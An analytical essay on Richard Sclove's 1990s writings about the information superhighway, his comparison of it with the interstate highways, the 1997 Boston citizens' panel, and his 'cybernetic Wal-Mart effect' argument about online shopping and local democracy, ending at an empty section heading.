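# Richard Sclove on the Information Superhighway, the Internet and Local Democracy

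## The information superhighway and Sclove's writings on it

Richard Sclove, an American political scientist, wrote between 1994 and 2000 about how computer networks might affect towns, local economies and local self-government. He founded the Loka Institute in Amherst, Massachusetts, a small nonprofit that campaigns for public participation in decisions about science and technology. In 1994 he and the writer Jeffrey Scheuer compared the planned "information superhighway" with the interstate highways. He also wrote about online shopping and communities that exist mainly on networks. Sclove worried throughout that business would design the networks for its own purposes, and that people who had no part in the design, including those who never used a computer, would live with the results.

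### The planned network

"Information superhighway" was the popular name for a high-capacity digital network that would reach homes, schools and firms. Officials called it the National Information Infrastructure, which the White House described as "a seamless web of communications networks, computers, databases, and consumer electronics". Soon after taking office in 1993, Vice President Al Gore created a task force under Commerce Secretary Ron Brown. The task force released its plan, *National Information Infrastructure: Agenda for Action*, on 15 September that year, according to the Congressional Research Service (1994).

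The information superhighway was distinct from the internet of the time. In December 1994 the Congressional Research Service put the number of internet users at 25 million and called the network "arguably a two-lane road". Even if all of them had lived in the United States, they would have been only about one in ten Americans. Penn State's *Taking The Scenic Route*, an article from the Clinton years, likewise compares the internet to state highways and back roads, and the superhighway to the faster interstates. Telephone companies and cable networks were already advertising a world in which people could call up databases and new movies from the couch.

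Gore drew the road comparison himself. In the White House's *Remarks by the Vice President at the National Press Club Newsmaker Luncheon* (1993), he said that the postwar boom in cars had overwhelmed the country's two-lane highways, and that the interstates built in response had contributed enormously to American economic dominance. He compared telephone lines to those two-lane roads, and the new network to a system of interstates and feeder roads, some of them optical fiber, others coaxial cable or wireless. Traffic would run both ways, so a household could send video as well as receive it. Sclove and Scheuer (1994) open *The Ghost in the Modem* by noting that Gore's father, a former senator, had championed the interstate system a generation earlier.

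Gore departed from the interstate model on ownership, however. Private companies would build the information highways and pay for most of them. The Information Infrastructure Task Force expected the private sector to "build and run virtually all" of the infrastructure. The administration's own investment came to $1–2 billion a year, according to the figures in *The Promise of the NII*. Gore's precedent was the telegraph. Congress paid for Samuel Morse's demonstration line but declined to build a national system, and private investors built one instead. Gore saw government's task as managing the transition from regulated monopolies to open competition.

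Telephone and cable companies were likely to build the superhighway. In *Remarks as Delivered by Vice President Al Gore to The Superhighway Summit*, Gore (1994) proposed letting cable companies, electric utilities and long-distance carriers sell local telephone service, and letting telephone companies offer video over networks open to other programmers. He would still bar a telephone company from buying the cable company in its own service area. Gore expected many places to have only one or two high-capacity wires for some time, and did not want a single firm to control access to homes and offices. He also challenged the industry to connect every classroom, library, hospital and clinic in the country by 11 January 2000.

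These safeguards dealt with prices, competition and access. Sclove thought they left out most of what mattered. In an interview with Talbott (1996) in *Issue #6* of the newsletter NETFUTURE, he praised the public-interest groups fighting for universal access, privacy and civic uses of the network. He added that even a complete victory for them would address none of his own concerns, which were about what a commercial network would do to economic and political life offline.

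While officials planned the future network, the existing internet was moving from government to commercial operation. Public agencies had paid for much of its backbone, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks. The government-run internet ended in the mid-1990s, according to the book excerpt *U.S. telecom policy faltered in early 1990s with failure of National Information* (2023), and commercial operators carried the traffic from then on. Users argued over the change on a mailing list named Commercialization & Privatization of the Internet. Someone forwarded Sclove and Scheuer's essay to the list the day after it appeared, calling it "too unusual to ignore".

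Sclove told Talbott that by the time most people were online and had begun to feel consequences they disliked, companies would have built the important decisions into systems costing billions of dollars. He wanted to involve the public before then, but admitted that it is politically difficult to mobilize people against a problem they have not yet had.

### Sclove, Scheuer and the Loka Institute

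In *Living Democracy*, a May 1996 radio interview on Democracy Now!, Sclove traced his interest in the subject to plans for nuclear plants in communities that had no say in the matter. He earned a master's degree in nuclear engineering and a doctorate in political science at MIT, according to *Richard Sclove*, a profile from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research center at Arizona State University.

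The Loka Institute, founded in 1987, did advocacy and research. It put much of its effort into importing European institutions that gave lay people a voice in technology policy. One model was the Dutch network of university "science shops", which answer research questions from unions, community groups and environmental organizations. Scheuer, who co-wrote the highway essay with Sclove, was a New York writer and a fellow of the institute. Sclove used the technology he criticized, running Loka's campaigns largely over the internet, distributing his essays by e-mail and counting himself among the "email junkies".

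### The writings and their versions

Sclove (1994) began with a general argument about technology policy in *Democratizing Technology*, published in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* on 12 January 1994, the day after Gore's speech in Los Angeles. The article criticized the Clinton administration's whole technology program, which included the information superhighway alongside robotics, high-speed trains and sewage systems. Sclove complained that the Pentagon and its weapons laboratories, elite academic scientists, and business dominated technology policy, while the citizens whose taxes paid for it had almost no part in it. The author note announced a forthcoming book called *Technology and Freedom*, which came out a year later under a different title. Sclove also gave the title "Democratizing Technology" to a separate 1995 article in the magazine *In Context*, which Elon University records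 in its database of 1990s predictions about the internet.

"The Ghost in the Modem" followed in *The Washington Post* on 29 May 1994. Sclove and Scheuer applied the general argument to the superhighway, using the history of the interstates as evidence. The essay introduced ideas that the later writings developed. Its recommendations, as Elon University quotes them, included a modest tax on electronic home shopping to fund local community projects. Elon University also records Sclove's remark to John Markoff of *The New York Times* that year that cyberspace would "finish what Wal-Mart started".

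Sclove's book *Democracy and Technology* (1995) is mostly about technologies other than computers, including automobiles, machine tools, hybrid crops and nuclear reactors. The American Political Science Association gave it the Don K. Price Award for the year's best book on science, technology and politics. A few pages under the heading "Cybersobriety" discuss virtual communities, or telecommunities, whose members deal with one another mainly through electronic networks and need not live near each other. Sclove doubted that such groups could be the foundation of a democratic society.

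Kling (1996) reprinted the highway essay under a new title, "On the Road Again? If Information Highways Are Anything like Interstate Highways – Watch Out!", in *Computerization and Controversy*, an anthology on the social effects of computing (pp. 606–612). Sclove and Scheuer (1997) republished it for computer professionals as *On the road again?* in the December issue of *Computers and Society* (pp. 12–14). A reply by the computer scientist Sara Baase, the most pointed criticism the essay drew, began on the next page.

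The last of the main texts is *Counter the cybernetic Wal-Mart effect*, an opinion piece published in The Christian Science Monitor on 28 March 2000. Sclove uses the phrase "cybernetic Wal-Mart effect" for a process in which people move part of their shopping online, local businesses close for lack of revenue, and eventually even residents who would rather shop in town have to buy online. He had been using the phrase for years. It appears with the proposed tax in the second part of his interview with Talbott (1996), in *Issue #7*, so the 2000 essay restates an argument he made before most online stores existed.

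Two versions of that essay are in circulation, and their differences matter for judging it. The newspaper version has no numerical example. *Counter the Cybernetic Wal-Mart Effect* (Sclove, 2000), the version that Loka e-mailed, has one, along with a fuller account of the mechanism and a supplementary note replying to Baase. It also relies on three terms from systems theory and economics. A positive feedback loop is a process whose result leads to more of the same result ("positive" here means self-reinforcing, not good). In a collective action problem, choices that are reasonable for each person lead to a worse outcome for the group. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbors.

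In the e-mailed version, Sclove described the essay as an excerpt from a longer forthcoming study, also called "Cybersobriety". According to its announced subtitle, the study would explain how a commercially driven internet threatened democratic self-governance, which policies could help, why they would not be adopted "and what to do instead". Loka was to send out a notice when the study was ready. It probably never appeared, although the evidence is thin. No published copy has come to light, and the CSPO profile of Sclove, which is selective, mentions his 1995 book, a 2010 report on technology assessment and a later book on other subjects, but not "Cybersobriety". The argument is publicly available only in a few book pages and some short essays, without any further evidence Sclove had gathered for it.

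### Technologies, laws and democracy

*Democracy and Technology* starts from the idea that technologies shape social life much as laws do. Like a law, a widely used technology can open some courses of action and close others for everybody, whether or not anybody intended it. Sclove's favorite example, which he gave in the *Chronicle* and again on the radio, is the American street. Cars made it noisy and dangerous, and air conditioning and television drew people indoors. The habit of sitting outside with the neighbors declined, even though each machine did its own job well and no legislature had voted to end the habit. As a result, people lost some of the everyday contact through which they come to know one another and learn to run a town together.

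If technologies act partly as laws do, who makes them is a political question. In a passage from the book that Elon University reproduces from a review by Scott London, Sclove wrote that many of the most important decisions come about through "a covert politics" inside corporate headquarters and government bureaucracies, or through the "tacit politics" of the marketplace. He saw no reason why citizens should accept technologies made this way when they would not accept legislation made this way. Brey (2007) groups the book with the work of the philosophers Langdon Winner and Andrew Feenberg, in a line of criticism that treats technology as a matter of power.

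An obvious weakness of the comparison is that people can decline to buy a product but not to obey a law. Sclove replied that refusing often becomes impossible once enough other people have adopted the product, because the alternatives disappear. That is a good reply where a technology drives out what came before it. Where the old way survives, the likeness to a law is much weaker, so the comparison has to be argued case by case. His claims about networks therefore depend on whether online life would displace local life or merely add to it.

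Sclove's conception of democracy goes beyond elections to include both how decisions are made and what results from them. Everyone whom a technology affects, including non-users, should have a real chance to influence it. But even a fairly made decision can leave people less able to govern themselves if it weakens the mutual understanding and capacity for joint action that self-government needs, or moves power to places where ordinary citizens have little influence. Sclove therefore gives great weight to local politics. He and Scheuer held that everyday citizens are more effective in small political settings than in distant ones.

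He also ranked democracy above other goods. On the radio he called it a "first-order consideration", arguing that people need it to decide fairly what else matters to them. In *Democracy and technology*, Sclove (1995) contended that democratic politics should take precedence over conventional economic reasoning in choices about technology. His argument shows that policy analysts should not leave out democratic effects, but it is less clear that it yields a ranking. Even if democracy comes first, someone still has to decide how much convenience to give up to avoid a given loss of local civic life, and a general principle cannot determine that amount.

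Of Sclove's more specific tests, the local self-governance criterion matters most for computer networks. Under this criterion, a technology should not undermine people's collective capacity to govern the place where they live. Another test is whether a technology spreads political influence evenly. Networks would fail this test if well-equipped "technorich cronies" could lobby senators electronically while poorer neighbors had no connection, an example Elon University quotes from page 80 of the book.

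On the procedural side, Sclove relied mainly on two devices, the consensus conference and the evaluated social trial. In a consensus conference, a Danish method also called a citizens' panel, about 15 lay people with no stake in an issue spend a couple of weekends learning about it, question experts and interest groups in public, deliberate among themselves and announce their judgment at a press conference. An evaluated social trial introduces a technology on a limited scale so that researchers can study its social effects before it spreads. For the information superhighway, Sclove suggested in the *Chronicle* that several towns each receive a different bundle of electronic services so that scholars could compare the results.

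## The comparison with interstate highways and the case for public participation

Sclove and Scheuer gave "The Ghost in the Modem" the subtitle *For Architects of the Info-Highway, Some Lessons From the Concrete Interstate*. They accepted Gore's comparison between the network and the interstates, but took it as a warning. They begin with the lobbying behind the highways, then trace the consequences for public transit, city neighborhoods, main streets and finally the location of political power. They state the digital parallel at some steps and leave the reader to draw it at others. Some of their history is wrong, and the mistakes weaken some parts of the argument much more than others.

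### Who wanted the highways

Sclove and Scheuer begin by disputing that Americans got superhighways because they loved cars. When Congress passed the Interstate Highway Act in 1956, they write, car sales were slack, only about half of families owned a car, and the public was not clamoring for new roads. They attribute the act to hard lobbying by car makers, road builders, and realtors who expected to profit from suburban subdivisions. They argue that, similarly, nothing guarantees that consumers and employees will have a freer choice about joining the electronic highway.

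The ownership figure of "about half" is wrong. According to *Statistical Tables Relating to the Diffusion of Well-Being, 1946-56* (1957), an appendix to the president's economic report, 73 percent of families owned a car in early 1956. "About half" fits 1948, when the figure was 54 percent. Sclove and Scheuer made the share of families without a car nearly twice as large as it was, although almost 14 million families did not own one.

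Whether car sales were slack matters less, because the pressure for roads came from vehicles already on them. The number of car-owning families also grew from 35 million to 37 million in the year before the Act. The historian Mark Rose reports in *PAR-Project Adequate Roads* that registered motor vehicles doubled from about 31 million at the end of the war to more than 62 million in 1955. The Chamber of Commerce estimated in 1950 that drivers in some New England cities spent nearly 40 percent of their trip time in traffic delays.

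Rose writes that everyone hated traffic jams and agreed that highways needed more money. Weingroff's *Kill The Bill*, a history of the 1955 legislation, also describes broad public support for the interstate plan. Sclove and Scheuer may be right that there was no clamor, since people can support a plan without campaigning for it, but they are wrong if they mean that the public was indifferent.

Interest groups did lobby over the bill, but they fought one another. In 1951 truckers, vehicle makers, oil companies and automobile clubs launched Project Adequate Roads, a coalition that wanted more construction on the busiest routes and lower federal fuel taxes. It collapsed within about two years, as state highway engineers decided they needed the federal tax money after all and truckers split among themselves.

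In 1955 the House rejected every highway bill. Rose attributes this largely to truckers, who objected to higher taxes on fuel and rubber, and to President Eisenhower and his Treasury secretary, who would not borrow the money instead. A speaker quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation also described great difficulty with the oil, tire and trucking interests. The 1956 Act passed once its sponsors found a combination the rival groups could accept, with more roads, moderate tax increases and no deficit. Realtors play no part in Rose's account.

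The evidence supports the claim that organized road users, engineers and officials settled the terms of the highway program among themselves, but not the broader claim that business talked Congress into roads the public had not wanted. Nobody in Rose's account represents the families without cars.

### The fuel tax, public transit and the need to own a car

Sclove and Scheuer single out two provisions of the Act. One supported freeways that ran directly into city centers, and the other reserved fuel-tax revenue for highway construction through the Highway Trust Fund. The fund could sustain its own growth, because the new roads it paid for made room for more driving, which produced more revenue. Buses and trains, which competed with cars, did not benefit from this cycle. Sclove and Scheuer argue that as cities and suburbs changed to suit the automobile, transit withered and more Americans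 had to buy a car to shop or hold a job.

Rose's history supports their view that the earmark was important. Organized road users had campaigned for years against spending fuel taxes on schools, welfare or anything other than roads. By late 1953, they had failed to get the federal tax abolished and agreed to a law dedicating it to highways.

The timing weakens the claim that people were compelled to buy cars. Car ownership rose from 54 to 73 percent of families between 1948 and 1956, before the Act could have forced anyone to buy one. Rising incomes are one obvious explanation, since real disposable income per person grew by 18 percent over the same years, according to the *Statistical Tables Relating to the Diffusion of Well-Being, 1946-56*. Transit was probably losing riders before the Highway Trust Fund existed, so the fund may have hastened the decline without starting it. Sclove and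 Scheuer give no figures that distinguish people who had to buy a car from people who had become able to afford one.

This is the most damaging weakness in Sclove and Scheuer's history, because their comparison between roads and networks depends most on compulsion. If people bought cars mainly because they wanted them, the interstates are a poor precedent for a network that people have to join. Sclove and Scheuer also don't say what would compel people to join one, and Gore's plan contained no equivalent of the Highway Trust Fund. A network could still become hard to refuse if shops, employers and public offices stopped dealing with people who were offline, but that claim would need separate evidence.

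### Neighborhoods, main streets and distant power

Sclove and Scheuer base their account of the damage to cities on the historian James Flink, who wrote that urban freeway programs destroyed many viable poor and minority neighborhoods. Elsewhere, new highways encircled such neighborhoods and cut them off. Black and Hispanic families who reached the middle class then used the same roads to move to the suburbs, taking money and cultural life with them. Sclove and Scheuer say only that this contributed to a new urban underclass. They do not say how much of the blame belongs to highways and how much to jobs, housing or schools.

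Sclove and Scheuer concede that laying cable would cause nothing like the immediate physical disruption of building a freeway. The parallel they draw is unequal treatment. A study released that week by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the Center for Media Education and other groups had found low-income and minority communities underrepresented in telephone companies' first plans for advanced networks. This is almost the reverse of the harm done by the freeways, which were built through poor neighborhoods that the new networks were bypassing. Sclove and Scheuer worried both that services would be withheld and that they would be imposed where people did not want them.

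Their argument about main streets is better supported. They argue that highways made shopping malls possible, and that malls and chain stores drew business away from downtowns. Weingroff confirms much of this in *Along the Interstates*, a Federal Highway Administration history. Thousands of small motels, diners and attractions on the older routes lost their customers when traffic moved to the interstates, and franchises grew up around the interchanges. Planners had hoped that expressways would revive central business districts, but developers used cheap land near the ramps for offices, apartments and enclosed shopping centers.

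Weingroff also points out that garish commercial strips, which Sclove and Scheuer list among the consequences of the interstates, existed before them. In 1941 a writer for *Nature Magazine* counted 2,500 billboards and 618 businesses along the 30 miles of U.S. 1 between Baltimore and Washington. The interstates, which drivers can enter only at interchanges, were partly a remedy for such roadsides. The digital parallel here is a general warning that electronic technology could extend the loss of shared places such as the general store, the soda fountain and the town square.

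Finally, Sclove and Scheuer concluded that the interstates had impaired democracy. The highways helped to integrate the national economy, and output soared while small local producers and shops declined. Towns came to depend more on national markets and distant corporate headquarters, which they could not control. Anyone who wanted to influence the local economy had to do so in a larger arena, where an ordinary citizen has less say. Sclove and Scheuer do not spell out the equivalent for networks, but their reasoning implies that if a network moves trade out of town, decisions about that trade move too.

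Weingroff's description of the new clusters around the interchanges strengthens this step. These "edge cities", as the journalist Joel Garreau named them, had the density and activity of a city but no government to run them, so residents had no town council to petition in the places where commerce had moved.

Local politics still had some force, however. Sclove and Scheuer themselves describe how environmentalists and local communities, rich and poor, rose against freeway construction in the 1960s and early 1970s, to the astonishment of transportation engineers. It is unclear how well such resistance would carry over to online services. People living along a planned freeway's route know early that they have a common interest, but an online service's customers may not share a neighborhood or face a construction date.

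### Where networks differ from roads

Some people disliked the highway metaphor from the start. *The Information Railroad*, an article from the same period, describes a labor conference where many participants objected that highways were "lifeless, ugly, unfriendly places". Sclove and Scheuer saw that objection as a reason to keep the metaphor. A better objection to it is that networks do not work like roads.

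Drivers can choose among the destinations along a highway but can hardly add one, whereas a union or a town can publish its own material on a two-way network. By 1997, Loka's e-mail bulletins went to about 9,000 people. This kind of use weakens the idea that the public are passive consumers. It does less to ease the worry about main streets, since a shopkeeper with an excellent website can still lose customers to a national seller.

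The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstates, whereas private companies were to build most of the information superhighway. People who stayed offline would therefore not have to subsidize it through a dedicated tax, and companies would lose money on services that nobody wanted. But because the interstates used public money, Congress had to vote on them, and several highway bills failed between 1954 and 1956, according to the National Archives. A telephone company could plan a network without such a vote.

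Adding a service to an existing network also costs little compared with building a road. A network operator can offer a new service in one town and then change or withdraw it, whereas a city cannot easily try a freeway for a year and then rebuild the houses it demolished. Competing services can also run over the same wires. Mistakes should therefore be easier to correct, although the physical lines are still expensive and withdrawing a service does not reopen the shops that closed while it ran. The low cost of experimenting weakens the comparison with highways, but it makes the trials Sclove and Scheuer propose more practical than any that highway planners could have attempted.

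### Why the procedure matters more than the resemblance

Sclove and Scheuer think the analogy between wires and roads matters because of the political procedures that create both, and their case does not depend on a close resemblance between the two. They think that if a wider range of people, including those without cars, had taken part in transportation planning, the country would probably have a smaller and different road system, with more public transit, less sprawl and less dependence on foreign oil. They point to critics such as Lewis Mumford, and to Europe and Japan, for alternatives.

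The correct car ownership figures make this less certain. A representative group of Americans in 1956 would have consisted largely of car owners who were tired of traffic jams, and it might well have asked for more highways. It could still have chosen differently about routes through cities or money for transit. Rose found that officials in Eisenhower's own Commerce Department also favored a mixed system, believing that fuller use of all forms of transportation would serve the economy best. They considered tolls partly for that reason, but organized road users would not accept them, and the mixed system had too few organized supporters.

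The procedural argument therefore holds despite the factual errors, even if the public did not oppose the highways. It assumes only that a few organized groups made choices affecting everyone, and that others would have raised considerations those groups had little reason to raise. But it does not show that wider participation would have produced the better cities Sclove and Scheuer imagine.

They drew three lessons for the information superhighway. The federal government should require social trials, with evaluations, of alternative electronic services. The country should also, as Elon University quotes them, "conserve cultural space" for face-to-face contact, traditional community life, leisure away from screens and time in nature. The tax on electronic shopping would be one way to do this. Finally, lay people should take part in decisions about technology. In support, they cited the Danish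 panels and Swedish, Norwegian and German methods for involving workers directly in designing new production systems.

The proposal to protect offline life follows from the history of streets and downtowns, which shrank without anyone deciding they should. Apart from the tax, however, it includes no institution to provide that protection.

Sclove developed the idea of social trials in his 1996 Democracy Now! interview. Companies already ran market trials before investing tens of billions of dollars in a telecommunications system, he said, so an independent study of the social effects could accompany them at little extra cost. He compared this with the environmental impact statements that the United States already had. Asked how likely such a study was, he answered, "Politically, not probable."

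Even if companies and officials agreed to trials, these could reveal only some of the effects. Trials can show effects that appear quickly and within one town, such as whether people visit their neighbors less, but they will tend to miss effects that depend on national adoption. According to Weingroff, the growth of edge cities surprised state and county officials. They would have learned little about it from a few miles of experimental freeway. A trial of home shopping in one town would similarly be little help in predicting what happens once most shops have lost part of their trade.

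### The 1997 citizens' panel

In April 1997 Loka and several partners, including Tufts University's program on international citizenship and MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, held the Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy, the first American consensus conference based on the Danish model. The political scientist David Guston attended the public sessions and studied the results in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998). The event cost about $64,000.

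Fifteen people from the Boston area served on the panel. Student volunteers recruited nine of them by calling about 1,000 random telephone numbers. The organizers found the other six through posters and community groups to get a better mix of race, age, education and computer use. Six of the fifteen had no experience with computers. The panel included a retired corrections officer, an engineer, an arts administrator and two unemployed people. Each panelist received $100 a day for seven days' work.

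After two weekends of preparation, the panelists heard 16 expert witnesses at Tufts, seven of them from companies, on questions the panel had chosen. They then wrote a four-page statement calling for protecting privacy online, requiring community involvement in telecommunications policy, and returning a share of high-tech companies' earnings to communities and nonprofit groups. A *Boston Globe* columnist thought the statement leaned "noticeably to the left".

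The choice of witnesses had weaknesses. Six of the 12 steering committee members also testified as experts, including Sclove, a leading advocate of such panels who had helped organize this one. Sclove later admitted that the panelists had heard from three enthusiasts for computers in schools and no critics. The panel then recommended more computers in schools, which annoyed one steering committee member, who had concluded from the same testimony that there was no evidence that computers improved learning.

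Seven to nine months later, Guston's students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the panelists. They asked how the panel had affected policy, policymakers' thinking, the experts and organizers, and the citizens. Nobody could name any law, regulation, budget or other public decision that the panel had changed. Three congressional staff members had received the report, and none had passed it beyond the immediate office. Representative Edward Markey, a leading Democrat on telecommunications, said he hoped others would repeat the process, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Ordinary Folks Recommend Good Policy*. Two members of his staff told Guston's team that the report was not timely.

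The panel had more effect on the people who took part. Nine of the 14 panelists said they had learned some or a lot about telecommunications, and all of them had followed the subject since. Eleven of 20 experts and organizers reported learning something about citizen participation, chiefly that ordinary people can reach reasoned judgments on technical questions, although many had already believed this. Only four panelists felt more able to influence public policy. All 14 said they would very likely serve again.

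The organizers intended the event mainly as a demonstration, so its lack of effect on policy is less of a failure. But Guston warned that once they had shown the method worked, holding more panels without a plan for influencing decisions would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

### Small, slow and easy to ignore

Such panels are open to the objections that 15 people cannot speak for a country, that deliberation takes too long, and that officials can ignore the outcome. In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End*, written during a 2010 fellowship, the communication scholar Dietram Scheufele doubted that public meetings were the right way to meet the need for participation in science policy.

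Sclove had replied to concerns about panel size in 1995, saying that hearing from 15 diverse citizens would be a marked improvement on the normal practice of hearing from none. For especially important questions, he suggested holding several panels or one larger one, and paying participants so that poorer and busier people could attend. His answer is fair only if the panel advises officials who also hear from others, rather than making the decision itself. The Boston organizers acknowledged that their selection probably favored civic-minded people. Health Canada describes a similar compromise in Calgary in 1999, where organizers chose 15 people from more than 350 volunteers for a panel on food biotechnology and excluded anyone associated with the industry or with advocacy groups.

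The process was less slow than it might seem, since the Boston organizers began telephoning in January and had a finished statement in early April. But they started late, because Congress had rewritten telecommunications law the year before. The regulatory decisions still to come were far more detailed than anything in the panel's statement.

Officials could still ignore a panel's advice, and Sclove's best evidence that panels can influence policy came from Denmark. He told Democracy Now! that Danish panels had led parliament to restrict the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, to go slowly on animal biotechnology, and to prohibit food irradiation except for dry spices. Guston also cites research that traces legislation to a 1989 Danish conference on human genome research. It is hard to know what parliament would have done without the panels, but they worked under a technology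 board that parliament had created, while the Boston panel had no official sponsor waiting for its advice.

Guston recommended closer ties to lawmakers and a narrower question, timed to a decision the lawmakers faced. That would probably make a panel more influential but somewhat less independent. The Boston panelists had received a briefing on the issues then before Congress and regulators, but they chose to discuss other things.

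## Online shopping, local economies and the proposed tax

The highway essay did not explain what would force people to join an electronic network. Sclove found a possible answer in shopping. In 1994 he told *The New York Times* that cyberspace would finish what Wal-Mart started. He added, according to Elon University, that interactive shopping would put "more traditional downtowns and more mom-and-pop stores out of business". This was only a forecast, and the idea of a cybernetic Wal-Mart effect later explained how it could happen.

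### How a town could lose its shops

In the e-mailed version of the 2000 essay, Sclove imagines a Wal-Mart opening on the edge of a town. Half the residents start doing a third of their shopping there, and the other half change nothing. If everyone spends the same amount, downtown loses about 16.7 percent of its revenue. Sclove thought this was enough to start closing shops, even though all the residents still do most of their shopping downtown. That is plausible for shops with thin profit margins, because their rent and heating costs stay the same when sales fall.

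A downtown with fewer shops has less to offer, so people who preferred it go to Wal-Mart more often, and more shops close. Sclove expected online commerce to have a stronger version of this effect, because local firms in nearly every trade, including travel agents, lawyers, stockbrokers and accountants, would face competitors from everywhere. A few local firms might thrive online, but he thought the high cost of attracting enough customers to a website would favor a few rich companies based elsewhere.

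Sclove does not say how strong the loop is, although his conclusion depends on it. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows why. Suppose that each dollar of lost revenue causes a further loss of *b* dollars in the next round. The total loss is then

16.7% × (1 + b + b² + …) = 16.7% / (1 − b).

Downtown eventually loses about 21 percent of its revenue if *b* is 0.2, 33 percent if *b* is 0.5, and all of it only if *b* reaches about 0.83. A positive feedback loop can therefore weaken and stop, so Sclove's warning that such systems "can easily burst limits and grow cancerously" applies only when the feedback is strong.

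In a real town, *b* would not stay constant. If a supermarket closes, neighboring shops may lose many of their customers. But if one of two hardware stores closes, the other may gain its customers, and landlords may cut rents to fill empty premises.

The claim about compulsion requires much less than a total collapse of downtown trade. Someone who wants to try on shoes before buying them loses that option once the last shoe shop closes, even if two-thirds of downtown's trade survives. Sclove's claim that residents lose options is therefore better supported than his prediction of the "demise" of Main Street.

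### What happened to retail

Both versions of the essay open with a projection that annual online sales would exceed $1.4 trillion by 2003. Sclove gives no source for it. Quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) add up to about $55.7 billion for 2003, about one twenty-fifth of the projected amount. All American retail sales that year came to roughly $3.2 trillion, so the projection would have required consumers to do more than 40 percent of their shopping online. It almost certainly included sales between businesses. Those sales are relevant to Sclove's worry about local suppliers and manufacturers, but including them makes the threat to shops look far larger than it was.

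Online retail did grow, though slowly. It made up 0.8 percent of retail sales when the essay appeared, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). The Bureau's latest figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is 17.2 percent before seasonal adjustment. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) gives nearly 18 percent for the same quarter, presumably after adjustment. The definition of retail affects the figure more than seasonal adjustment does. The trade publisher Digital Commerce 360, which uses a narrower definition, put the online share at 25.0 percent in late 2025, when the official figure was 16.6 percent.

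The official online share of retail sales is now close to the one-sixth in Sclove's example, but his imaginary downtown loses that revenue all at once, while online sellers gained their share over a quarter of a century in a growing market. Offline sellers' dollar sales rose even in the past year, when they received about two-thirds of the increase in retail spending. The official share also includes online orders from local shops, because the Census Bureau counts any order placed over the internet.

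The pandemic gives a rough test of the loop. The online share jumped from 11.9 to 16.3 percent in one quarter of 2020, as shops shut and people stayed home. If the loop were strong across the country, the closures should have kept pushing the share up, but it fell to 14.2 percent by the spring of 2022, about where the earlier growth of roughly one percentage point a year would have taken it. But emergency aid kept some shops in business, and a national average can hide towns that never recovered.

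The best evidence on individual shops comes from Chava, Oettl and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Destruction?*. They studied a major online retailer whose warehouses grew from three at the start of 2000 to more than 90 by the end of 2016. A nearby warehouse means faster delivery, so each opening suddenly increased online competition. Using 39 warehouses that opened after 2009, they compared counties that already had one nearby with counties that would get one later. They found no sign that the retailer had chosen places where retail was already declining.

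After a warehouse opened, sales at the average nearby store fell by 4 percent and its staff by 2.1 percent. A store's annual chance of closing, normally 13.6 percent, rose by three percentage points. Small and young stores were the most likely to close, and 8.1 percent fewer small stores opened. Hourly retail workers earned about $825 less a year, mostly because they worked fewer hours. Chava and colleagues estimate that, in total, retail lost 938 jobs per county per quarter, while transport and warehousing gained 256 and food services gained 143.

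These results support the first step of Sclove's argument, that online competition closes small local shops. They do not measure the loop, because they do not distinguish people who chose to buy online from people whose local shop had closed. Chava and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people buy less online when a store opens near them. People probably also buy more online when a nearby store closes, which would make *b* greater than zero, though not necessarily close to 0.83.

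For a long time, small shops faced a bigger threat than online sellers. Hortaçsu and Syverson (2015) found in *The Ongoing Evolution of US Retail* that warehouse clubs, big membership stores that sell in bulk, had affected retail more than e-commerce had up to then.

Some people had expected the internet to help small towns. Bradner (1999), in *Will the Internet Wal-Mart Wal-Mart?*, thought small towns might revive if the internet ruined the superstores. He argued that large retailers were too slow for online business and could not cut prices on the web without taking sales from their own stores. But Wal-Mart became one of the country's largest online sellers, and the warehouse study suggests that small shops suffered more than large ones.

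### From closed shops to weaker self-government

Sclove connects the local economy to democracy in two ways, the first of which is through social ties. In a 1995 newspaper interview that Elon University quotes, he said that people on their way to work meet others they would not otherwise encounter, and that someone who works, shops and learns at home might forget that disadvantaged people exist. In the 2000 essay, he argues that as a local economy shrinks, people lose mutual understanding and the ability to act together. The National Research Council's *The Impact of Global E-Commerce on Local Values* similarly describes commerce as "some of the glue for a society" and warns that online sellers could weaken the values built into local trade by taking its customers.

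Research on Wal-Mart comes closest to testing this, but the findings conflict. In *Wal-Mart and Social Capital*, Goetz and Rupasingha (2006) studied social capital, the networks and habits of trust that help people cooperate. They suggested that a town loses some of its local leaders when its storeowners go out of business. They concluded that the presence of a Wal-Mart "depresses social capital stocks in local communities", according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Wal-Mart Destroys Social Capital, Study Finds*. Pacific Standard's *Researchers not Buying the Wal-Mart Effect* explains that they measured social capital largely by counting local associations.

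The economists Art Carden, Charles Courtemanche and Jeremy Meiners replied in 2009 with a study of what people did, using county data and surveys of individuals. Their indicators, which they list in an article for the Independent Institute, included club meetings, worship, dinner parties, volunteering and voting. They measured exposure by the number of Wal-Marts per 10,000 residents and by the cumulative number since 1979. Good Authority's *Does Walmart Hurt Social Capital* reproduces their finding that the effect was statistically insignificant in most versions of the analysis.

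Both results can be true, since a town can lose some of its associations while its residents see friends and vote as before. If so, the damage is narrower than Sclove feared. Neither study is about online shopping, which, unlike Wal-Mart, doesn't give neighbors a place to run into each other.

The second connection is through power. Sclove expected, as in the highway essay, that towns would lose power along with trade. Greenfield, Massachusetts, about 20 miles from Sclove's Amherst, shows how this can happen. In the mid-1990s the activist Al Norman led a ballot initiative that narrowly overturned a rezoning for a Wal-Mart, and opponents blocked two later attempts. In 2018 the town still had a Main Street with dozens of businesses, including a bookstore and an independent department store. But according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Econlib, customers were moving online, and the town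 had no zoning decision to fight. The case supports Sclove's claim about local power better than any of the studies support his claim about social ties.

### The tax and its critics

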